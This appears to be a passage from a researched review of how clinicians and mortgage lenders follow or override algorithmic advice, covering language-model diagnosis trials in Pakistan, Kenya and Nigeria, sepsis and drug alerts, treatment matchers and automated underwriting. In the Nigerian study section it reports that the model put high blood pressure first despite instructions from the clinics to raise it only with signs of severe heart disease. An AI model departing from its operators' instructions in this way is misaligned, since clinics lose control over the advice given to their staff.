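In the experiment by Goh and colleagues, 50 US physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest pain and answered four multiple-choice questions. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman. After each answer, the physicians saw GPT-4's response or chatted with it, and could then revise. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw the white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman, so the physicians in each group must have changed at least 17% of their answers.

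At first, only 12% of them chose to send the patient to the emergency department, the right answer, while 62% chose a stress test within two to three days.

The experiment shows that doctors will abandon a first answer for a better one. It used a single case, had no group that reconsidered without GPT-4, and did not include deliberately wrong advice. GPT-4's answers later changed, which suggests that with a different version, some physicians might have received advice supporting the mistake that most of them had already made.

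Goh and colleagues also summarise two related trials, which show how ignoring good advice hurts physicians' performance. In the trial on diagnosis, 50 physicians did not do significantly better with a language model than with conventional resources, even though the model alone did better than they did. In the trial on treatment decisions, the model improved the physicians' performance, but physicians using it still did not beat the model alone.

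### When researchers plant the mistakes

Qazi and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of wrong advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside ordinary reference sources. Half saw the real recommendations, while the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

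Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 20. The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

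These averages include three cases in which both groups saw the same sound advice. If the planted errors had no effect on those three, the score would have fallen by about 28 points in the other three, and first-choice diagnoses there would have been right about 62% of the time. So the physicians given wrong advice probably still reached the right diagnosis in most of those cases, but far less often than the other group.

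Twenty hours of training did not prevent this, but there was no untrained group for comparison, so it is unclear whether the training helped. Researchers have since tested nudges as a remedy in a 2026 trial, which is discussed with the other safeguards.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu responded to the trial by arguing that wrong information from any source has this effect. Doctors also make mistakes after a wrong referral letter or a confident remark from a colleague. On this reading, the trial measured how misleading information affects diagnosis, and it may not matter that the information came from software.

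The trial can't settle the matter, because all the advice came from the same source and nobody worked without it. A better test would randomly assign doctors to four groups. Three would get the same wrong diagnosis in the same words, but one would believe it came from a language model, another from a senior colleague, and the third from a reference website. The fourth would get no advice. If the wrong diagnosis did equal damage under all three labels, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. If it did more damage under the language model's label, that would be evidence of automation bias. The test should also include correct advice under each label, since doctors who trust software more may also gain more when it is right.

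A wrong diagnosis harms the patient just as much whether the doctor was misled by a language model or a colleague, but the remedy depends on whether doctors defer too readily to both. If they do, warnings about AI will do little, and doctors need better habits for checking any second opinion.

### Two studies in Kenya

In early 2025, Penda randomly assigned about half of its clinicians to use AI Consult. Korom and colleagues, a team from Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without. OpenAI paid for the study, which tested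 its model, and took part in the analysis.

Those reductions are for March and April. In February, when clinicians had the tool and some initial training, the reductions were 6% for diagnosis and 4% for treatment, small enough to be due to chance. Clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, so Penda began coaching them. It appointed a "peer champion" at each clinic, tracked the share of each clinician's visits that ended with an unresolved red alert, and showed clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. The March and April results therefore reflect both the tool and the coaching.

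This coaching complicates the question of deference because the measure Penda tried to improve is close to an agreement rate. A clinician can improve it by considering each alert carefully or by changing whatever the software flags. Among visits in which the diagnosis was still red at the end, raters found a diagnostic error in 46% and no serious problem with the diagnosis in the other 54%.

Patients reported little difference. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of those treated by clinicians with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated by clinicians without it. This difference could be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered the calls.

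Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of outcomes, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which used a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

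Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the split between the two groups varied by clinic. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another contributed 90 with it and 585 without it. Neither result shows that the tool changed how often treatment failed.

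Across 2,000 visits, reviewers again preferred the notes written with the tool, giving higher ratings to the diagnoses, the treatment plans and the completeness of the record. But patients with a high temperature received antibiotics at nearly the same rate, 76% with the tool and 79% without it.

### Two judges of the same plan

The Nigerian study helps explain how notes can improve more than care does. Health workers at the two clinics in Kano saw 660 patients, wrote a plan for each, read the model's feedback and revised the plan if they wished. The model was OpenAI's o1-mini, according to the trial's registry entry, Abaluck's *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (2025). An on-site physician then independently examined and treated each patient, and afterwards compared the health worker's plans from before and after the feedback without being told which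 was which.

Abaluck and colleagues restricted these comparisons to the later part of the study, because a software fault had kept the plans in the same order at the start. The physicians found something wrong with 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The revised plans left out needed medication slightly less often, but included more useless tests. The health workers were much more positive, and said the feedback had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits.

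Laboratory tests gave little support to the health workers' view. After reading the feedback, they added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, which found one case of each. They also dropped 30 unnecessary malaria tests that would have been negative, and one that would have been positive. In that case, the model had advised confirming a positive result before treating, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug.

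Academic physicians who never met the patients reviewed the notes for 59 of them. The researchers had picked these patients because the on-site physicians had rated the original plan as especially harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans. The academic physicians found errors in about 63% of the original plans and 48% of the revised ones, while the on-site physicians found errors in about 93% and 90% for the same patients.

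The researchers traced much of this disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, which the academics gave the revised plans more credit for addressing. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the on-site physicians may have judged from meeting the patients that the extra treatment wouldn't work. The model's instructions were to mention high blood pressure only alongside signs of severe heart disease, because the clinics considered it a low priority. In the sample response about the painful leg, the model put it first anyway. The academics may therefore have valued some advice that the clinics had asked the model not to give.

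### Why better ratings need not mean healthier patients

Reviewers who rate a note see only what is in it. AI Consult flags missing vital signs and gaps in the history, so clinicians who respond to it write fuller notes, which may earn better ratings even when the patient gets the same medication. Reviewers also can't tell when a note omits a symptom, but the on-site physicians in Kano could, because they had examined the patient.

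Even a real reduction in errors may barely affect an outcome as rare as treatment failure. Suppose every treatment failure in Kenya came from a treatment error, and the tool prevented 13% of harmless and dangerous errors alike. Failures would then fall by 13%, from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall from 20 to 10. To detect a fall to 17 reliably, they would have needed roughly 40,000 patients in each group, and more to allow for differences between clinicians. They had fewer than 5,000. Some failures happen despite good treatment, so the expected benefit is even smaller and the trial would have to be larger still.

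The two Kenyan results are therefore compatible. The tool could have reduced errors by as much as the first study found without having a detectable effect in the second. Some benefits, such as those of treating high blood pressure, also take years to appear, and the trial followed patients for two weeks. But better ratings do not prove that patients benefited, and a benefit too small or too slow for the trial to detect remains unproven.

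### How often clinicians changed their plans

| Study | Model | What clinicians did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 (2023) | Changed at least 18% of their answers |
| Korom and colleagues | GPT-4o | Left a red alert unresolved in about 20% of visits after coaching; the figure was about 40% for clinicians who could not see the alerts |
| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o (May 2025) | Followed the advice in red alerts fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2% |
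| Abaluck and colleagues | o1-mini (September 2024) | Changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, diagnoses for 41% and tests for 33%; followed 34% of recommendations |

These figures count different things and can't be ranked, but they show that clinicians in working clinics accepted some of the advice and not all of it. The Kenyan trial and the Nigerian study give conflicting evidence on whether they accepted the right advice.

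In the Kenyan trial, a panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The panel considered the clinician's response to the advice unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians had rejected the advice outright in only 232 of the 1,000 cases, so they had followed it partly or fully in at least 484 of the unjustified ones. The panel seems to have objected mainly that clinicians followed too little of some good advice. It rated the advice as unsafe or inappropriate in only 42 cases, too few to show precisely how clinicians handle bad advice.

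The advice in Nigeria was more mixed. The model made nearly four recommendations per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the on-site physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers followed about 37% of the first kind and 34% of the second, so judged by the physician's plan, they could hardly tell good advice from bad. That plan is an imperfect standard, and Abaluck and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5, to sort the recommendations, so a difference of a few percentage points means little. But if the health workers had been good at filtering out bad advice, the difference should have been larger.

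Poor notes explain only a small part of the bad advice. When the researchers reran the model with the physician's record of the patient's symptoms, its suggestions about tests improved. But it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

The models available in late 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-mini, and should make fewer bad recommendations. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it was fast, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time. If health workers keep following good and bad advice at nearly the same rate, their plans will improve as the models do, but they will still catch few of the remaining mistakes.

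## Risk alerts and matching patients to treatments

Clinicians in the Kenyan and Nigerian studies acted on only some of the language models' advice. Hospital doctors override most drug alerts, including almost 99% of them in one hospital. But in two experiments published in 2026, physicians kept following an algorithm's labels even as the results they saw showed that the labels were wrong.

Risk-alert software predicts an event, such as a dangerous infection, and interrupts the clinician when the predicted risk passes a threshold. A different kind of software matches patients to treatments by estimating how much a particular patient would gain from a treatment.

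### From a risk score to an alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if they get antibiotics and fluids early. Epic Systems, a large supplier of patient-record software, sells hospitals a program that predicts it. The current version, described in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), uses 66 features to calculate a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. The model is a collection of small decision trees, in which each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 25 does not mean a 25% chance of sepsis. Each hospital chooses the score at which an alert appears.

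Tuttle and colleagues tested the program on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, during a period when it calculated scores without showing them to staff. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommended for a first evaluation, the program flagged 62% of the stays with sepsis and 12.4% of those without it. Only 3.3% of stays involved sepsis, so in 1,000 stays the program would flag about 20 of the 33 patients with sepsis and about 120 of the 967 without it, or six false alerts for every true one. A hospital that lowers the threshold catches more sepsis but gets more false alerts.

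That calculation counts each stay once, but staff may see many alerts about the same patient. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one. If a nurse needed two minutes to check each alert, finding one real case would take 50 minutes.

The method of counting also changes the AUC, a common measure of accuracy. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. It was 0.86 when the researchers counted stays and 0.62 when they counted predictions. Many hospitals mute the program for some hours after an alert to spare their staff repeated alerts. When the researchers simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced useful later alerts.

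### Predicting the wrong thing

Epic released the original version of its sepsis alert program in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in 2021. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Sánchez points out that clinicians had little chance of noticing how poorly it performed, because they see alerts one patient at a time.

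Part of the trouble was how Epic labelled sepsis cases in the data used to train the program. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The program had therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. An alert is little use to a doctor who has already started treatment, and a program trained this way learns little about the cases that doctors miss.

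A care-management algorithm had a similar but less visible fault. US health systems use software to choose which patients with complex needs to offer the limited places in extra-care programmes. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used product that predicted each patient's future healthcare costs. Cost was a flawed stand-in for need because, although sick people usually cost more, health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The gap was about $1,800 a year for people with the same number of chronic conditions, according to *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024).

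The software treated lower spending as a sign of better health. At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Like the medical school's admissions program, the algorithm could look accurate when measured against its own label. A doctor who reviewed only the patients it selected would not have noticed the fault either, because the patients it harmed were not on the list. Insurers that predict how long a patient will stay in care face the same question of whether past use of care is a good measure of need.

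### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems that had all made this adjustment. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original version. When thresholds were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, roughly twice the share for the original. The new version also kept most of its accuracy when researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

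Staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copies another's threshold could get far more alerts than it expects or miss many more patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

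Wong and colleagues did not test whether the alerts save lives. There is better-known evidence on that question for a rival system, TREWS, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2026. According to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on its alerts. But the study behind this figure compared patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours with patients whose alerts were not confirmed in that time. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* notes that clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed shifts, or to patients who are more obviously ill. Good staffing would make the alerts look more effective than they are, and more severe illness would make them look less effective, so even the direction of the error is hard to know.

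*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of various alert systems and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used them. Randomised evidence is scarcer, but *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial at one centre in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert and about 60% without it. That is a real change in what doctors did, though it doesn't show how many more patients survived.

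### Most drug alerts get overridden

Prescribing software also interrupts doctors when a drug might interact with another or trigger an allergy. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of interaction alerts and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of them, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so we can infer almost nothing about safety from the override rate alone.

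Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, looked at why doctors reject so many drug allergy alerts. At a large hospital in Alabama, the software issued 101,492 alerts in 2023, and prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. In only 9.7% of alerts was the prescribed drug the one on the patient's allergy list. The rest concerned related drugs, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded allergy to morphine. In 70% of alerts, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert, and in 52% they had received it since staff recorded the allergy, so most of the overrides were probably sensible.

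But the doctors seem to have barely distinguished serious warnings from trivial ones. They overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers that they often anticipate a false alert and click any reason to get past it.

Hospitals can make alerts harder to ignore. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied 123,914 prescriptions that software flagged at a Shanghai hospital:

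| What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions stopped |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing; the alert was only a reminder | 1% |
| Revise the prescription or write down a reason | 54% |
| Revise the prescription | 97% |

The hospital used different levels for different problems, so the level may not explain the whole difference. A stopped prescription also does not prove that the software was right. Some doctors' written reasons went to a pharmacist, who had 30 seconds to respond. Pharmacists decided 1,089 cases and approved the doctor's prescription in about 80% of them, which suggests that many of the doctors who objected had good reasons.

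### Estimating what a treatment does for one patient

A risk score can identify a patient who is likely to die without showing which treatment would help. A treatment matcher tries to estimate the difference that a treatment would make:

effect for a patient with characteristics *x* = E[*Y*(1) | *x*] − E[*Y*(0) | *x*]

*Y*(1) is the patient's outcome with the treatment, *Y*(0) is the same patient's outcome without it, and E[… | *x*] means the average over patients with characteristics *x*. If 70% of such patients would recover with a drug and 20% without it, the drug's effect is 50 percentage points.

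Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same patient, so the software has to compare different patients, and in ordinary hospital records the treated and untreated patients are rarely alike. Suppose doctors give a useful drug mostly to the sickest patients (the figures are invented):

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severely ill | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
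| Mildly ill | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 1,000 | 160 (16%) |

The drug lowers the risk of death by ten percentage points in severely ill patients and by five in mildly ill ones. But 25% of all treated patients die, compared with 16% of untreated patients, so a program that ignored severity would estimate that the drug raises the risk of death. Statisticians call this confounding by severity. The program can avoid it by comparing patients who are equally ill, but only if the records show how ill they were. If a doctor chose the drug because a patient looked grey and nobody recorded that, the program can't correct for it.

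Random assignment solves the problem by making the treated and untreated groups alike on average. But trials usually report an average effect, and a treatment that helps most patients may harm some. *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* (2026) discusses when doctors can do better than a trial's average. If half of patients do better with surgery and half with a drug, a doctor who can tell them apart will get better results than either group in a trial. A doctor with poor judgement may withhold a treatment from the patients it would help.

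Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied a tool that matches treatments to patients who already have sepsis. It learned from the records of 21,065 patients. For a new patient, it finds the most similar past patients and estimates the risk of death under twelve combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. It then recommends the combination with the lowest estimated risk.

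In the records of another 6,928 patients, following the matcher's recommendations was associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' choices. The advantage disappeared in the complicated cases where doctors most want help, such as patients with abnormal results in several organs. Both results come from ordinary hospital records, so unrecorded differences in how ill patients were could distort them.

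### Cancer treatment and the Watson lesson

IBM's Watson for Oncology, trained by specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, recommended cancer treatments. Much of the published evidence for it measured agreement with doctors. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) compared its advice with the decisions of an expert panel in Bengaluru on 638 breast cancers and reported 93% agreement. They counted a match if Watson had either recommended the panel's choice or listed it for consideration. The panel had also reconsidered, without seeing Watson's advice, the cases where the two first differed.

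Agreement of this kind shows that software trained by one group of specialists makes recommendations similar to another group's. It doesn't measure whether patients live longer, and a recommendation that is better than the panel's lowers the software's score. In 2018 the news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations, and found that the training had relied on a small number of invented cases. IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business in 2022.

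Spratt and colleagues (2023) examined a more useful question: which men with prostate cancer benefit from hormone therapy. They trained a model on tissue images and clinical data from men in randomised trials, then tested it on a separate trial that had randomly assigned 1,594 men to radiotherapy with or without hormone therapy. The model identified about a third of the men as likely to benefit. In that third, hormone therapy cut the rate at which cancer spread to distant parts of the body by about 66%. In the rest, it made no clear difference. Because the treatment was randomly assigned, differences in how severe the men's cancer was can't easily explain the result. This is much better evidence than agreement with a panel, although the researchers applied the model to a finished trial and did not test what doctors would do with its advice.

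### When the outcomes contradict the label

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would notice that an algorithm for matching patients to treatments was wrong. They ran two online experiments with 223 physicians in total, who each treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

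| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| Gave the drug to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Gave the drug to "barely sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "barely sensitive" (0–100) | 51 | 47.2 |
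| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians withheld a good drug from many patients who would have benefited. In the second, they concluded that a useless drug worked, and worked better in patients with the favourable label.

Following the AI's labels made its mistake harder for physicians to detect. In the first experiment, physicians gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 19 of those 30 recovered, compared with 14 of 30 in the other group. A physician who kept a rough count of recoveries under each label would have thought the AI was right. To find the mistake, physicians had to compare treated patients across the two groups, and do the same for untreated patients. In the second experiment, they left only about six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which gave them little to compare with.

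As in the trial in Pakistan, no group got the same advice from another source, so the effect may not be specific to AI. The participants were also recruited online and reported their own profession. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the label may have been reasonable at first, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease. The physicians' final ratings, made after 60 patients, are harder to defend.

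### Why doctors dismiss some advice and follow other advice

A doctor who gets an allergy alert has already chosen a drug, often knows that the patient has taken it safely, and has seen many similar warnings followed by no harm. Accepting the alert means finding another drug. The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues had no plan of their own and no other information about the patient, and they lost nothing by following the label.

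*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts in a shift reported being less vigilant, and overrode more alerts, than those who got fewer than ten. The researchers surveyed the nurses only once, so busy wards may account for some of the difference.

Clinicians seem to respond very differently to the same alert depending on what they know about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. Clinicians accepted 63% of the 2,361 alerts. They accepted 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and, the published counts imply, 96% when the patient had not. The gap fits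 the idea that clinicians accept a warning unless they have their own reason to doubt it, though some of the patients with earlier prescriptions may have needed the drug more.

Physicians can also use advice without accepting or rejecting it outright. Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 US critical care physicians six complicated sepsis cases and had a panel of experts rate every possible treatment. The matcher's single recommendation was the best treatment in only 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice, although the difference could be due to chance.

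Physicians who saw the recommendation chose exactly that plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8% for unaided physicians, and poor advice influenced them about as much as good advice. But when the advice was poor, many chose a neighbouring plan, such as one with a little more fluid, and those plans were often the best ones. Some physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. Physicians can correct a dose in this way because a poor recommendation may be only one step away from a good one, whereas a wrong diagnosis or a meaningless label gives them no nearby answer to choose.

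## Credit scores and automated mortgage underwriting

A mortgage underwriter usually has to say yes or no, under rules set by whoever will buy or insure the loan, whereas the physicians treating sepsis could reduce the effect of poor advice by choosing a plan close to the one recommended. In 2018 and 2019, US mortgage lenders reached the same result as their software on about 91% of applications, but this rate is little help in judging how far they deferred to it. Experiments that varied lenders' freedom to depart from software are more informative. Human judgement improved lending in some and made it worse in others.

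### From a default probability to points

A scorecard is a table that awards an applicant points for each entry in their file. The points add up to a score, which stands for the odds of repayment: the number of borrowers who repay for each one who defaults. Suppose a bank gives 500 points to an applicant with even odds, and 20 more points each time the odds double (all the figures in this example are invented):

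score = 500 + 20 × log₂(odds of repaying)

An applicant with a 7% chance of default, like the one in the first section, has odds of 93 to 7, or about 13.3 to 1. Going from 1 to 13.3 takes about 3.73 doublings, so the score is 500 + 20 × 3.73, or about 575. The 5% and 10% thresholds from that example correspond to about 585 and 563 points.

The applicant's 575 points might come from these entries:

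| Entry in the file | This applicant | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting points | | 500 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | One | 15 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 40% | 20 |
| Age of oldest account | 8 years | 25 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 35% | 15 |
| Total | | 575 |

Developers usually work out the points with logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each entry multiplies the odds of repaying when the other entries stay the same. If borrowers with no missed payments have four times the odds of borrowers with one, a clean record adds 40 points, 20 for each doubling of the odds. With a clean record, this applicant would score 615, and their estimated chance of default would fall from 7% to about 1.8%.

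Because a scorecard adds up points, anyone can see which entries lower an applicant's score the most. This helps US lenders write the notices they must send to tell applicants why they were refused. But addition also makes a scorecard rigid, since one missed payment lowers the score by 40 points whether the applicant has no savings or enough to cover five years of payments.

Machine-learning models can weigh one entry differently depending on another. A model made of many small decision trees, the type used in Epic's sepsis program, can give a missed payment a lot of weight when the applicant's savings are low and almost none when they are high. This may help it predict default better, but it has no table of points to show why an applicant got a particular score.

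*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes Credit2B, a company that scores businesses for the suppliers that sell to them on credit. Its older score added up a few hand-picked measures. In 2017 the company replaced it with a neural network that learns from millions of past transactions to sort customers into late and timely payers. The software turns the probability of paying on time into a score from 0 to 100, then uses the score to recommend a credit limit. Company staff reported that the network was 30% more accurate than large competitors' models.

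Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, found that automated credit scoring raised a large car lender's profits by roughly $1,000 per loan. About half of the increase came from screening out high-risk borrowers and half from offering more generous loans to low-risk ones.

A credit score is normally only an input to a lender's decision. However, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's top court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

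### A mortgage application, step by step

Most US lenders don't carry the full risk of the mortgages they make. They sell many of them to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies. The Federal Housing Administration insures other loans, and the Department of Veterans Affairs guarantees still others. An automated underwriting system (AUS) checks an application against these institutions' standards.

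*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) describes how an application moves through this process. A hypothetical applicant might earn $7,000 a month and want to borrow $285,000 to buy a $300,000 house. The new mortgage and their existing debts would together cost $2,940 a month.

1. A loan officer checks the applicant's credit score and stated income and suggests a type of loan. Some people with weak figures give up at this stage, so they never appear in the data on applications.
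2. The applicant supplies payslips, tax returns and bank statements, and the lender enters the application into an AUS. The most common is Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter. It considers credit-report entries such as late payments and the share of credit limits in use. It also considers savings, the property type, the loan as a share of the house's value (here 95%) and debt payments as a share of income (here 42%). It can't use race or neighbourhood. Fannie Mae publishes the list of factors but not the formula.
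3. The system estimates whether the risk is low enough and checks whether the loan meets the programme's other rules, such as a maximum size. If the answer to both is yes, it recommends acceptance. If not, the lender can still approve the loan after a person has assessed it.
4. The lender applies any stricter rules of its own, which the industry calls overlays. A lender that caps debt payments at 40% of income would refuse this applicant even if the system had accepted them. Lenders add such rules partly because they may have to buy back a loan that turns out to break the programme's rules.
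5. An underwriter verifies the application and makes the final decision. Suppose the employer can't confirm $700 of the monthly income. Debt payments then come to 46.7% of income, and an application that passed in step 3 may now fail. The underwriter can also decide in the applicant's favour, for instance by accepting an explanation for an old missed payment.

The rules on credit scores loosened in 2025. In July, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 as an alternative to the FICO score. In November, Fannie Mae removed the minimum score of 620 for loans that go through Desktop Underwriter. These changes may affect the system's estimate of risk less than they seem to, because the factors on Fannie Mae's list come from the credit report and do not include the credit score itself.

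Lenders also use these systems for many of the loans they don't sell. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics*, estimate that lenders ran around two-thirds of the mortgages they made in 2023 through Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's system. Bhutta and colleagues found that 77% of the loans lenders kept on their own books had gone through an automated underwriting system.

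### What 9% disagreement means

Bhutta and colleagues examined about 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 for ordinary 30-year, fixed-rate mortgages. They left out applications that borrowers withdrew or never completed. Lenders denied 10% of the applications, and automated underwriting systems did not accept 6%. The lender's decision differed from the system's result in 9%.

These three figures are enough to work out how often lenders departed from the systems in each direction. Lenders denied four percentage points more applications than the systems turned down. So the share that the system accepted and the lender denied must be four points larger than the share that the system didn't accept and the lender approved. The two shares add up to 9%, which makes them 6.5% and 2.5%. Out of 1,000 applications:

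| | Lender approved | Lender denied | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System accepted | 875 | 65 | 940 |
| System did not accept | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Lenders therefore denied about 7% of the applications that the system accepted (65 of 940) and approved roughly 40% of the rest (25 of 60). Because the published figures are whole percentages, the true approval rate for the rest could be anywhere from about a third to a half.

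Most of the 91% agreement rate would arise by chance. If lenders had ignored the systems and approved a random 90% of applications, they would still have agreed with the systems in 85.2% of cases (0.94 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.10). A lender that hopes to sell a loan also has a commercial reason to follow the buyer's system, even if its underwriter checked every document and would have decided differently.

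The 9% is no better as a measure of independent judgement. An underwriter who denies an accepted application because the appraisal came in low isn't rejecting the system's assessment, which was based on a different property value. Applications the system doesn't accept go to a person for assessment, so a lender that approves one may be using the process as intended.

A better test would compare applications that narrowly passed the system with ones that narrowly failed. The applicants would be nearly identical, so any jump in approvals at the cutoff would show how much the recommendation mattered. The test wouldn't show whether underwriters trusted the system or lenders wanted a loan they could sell.

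### Racial gaps in the systems and in lenders' decisions

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lender denied | 8% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| System did not accept | 5% | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| Lender and system disagreed | 8% | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| Average credit score | 726 | 685 | 703 | 738 |

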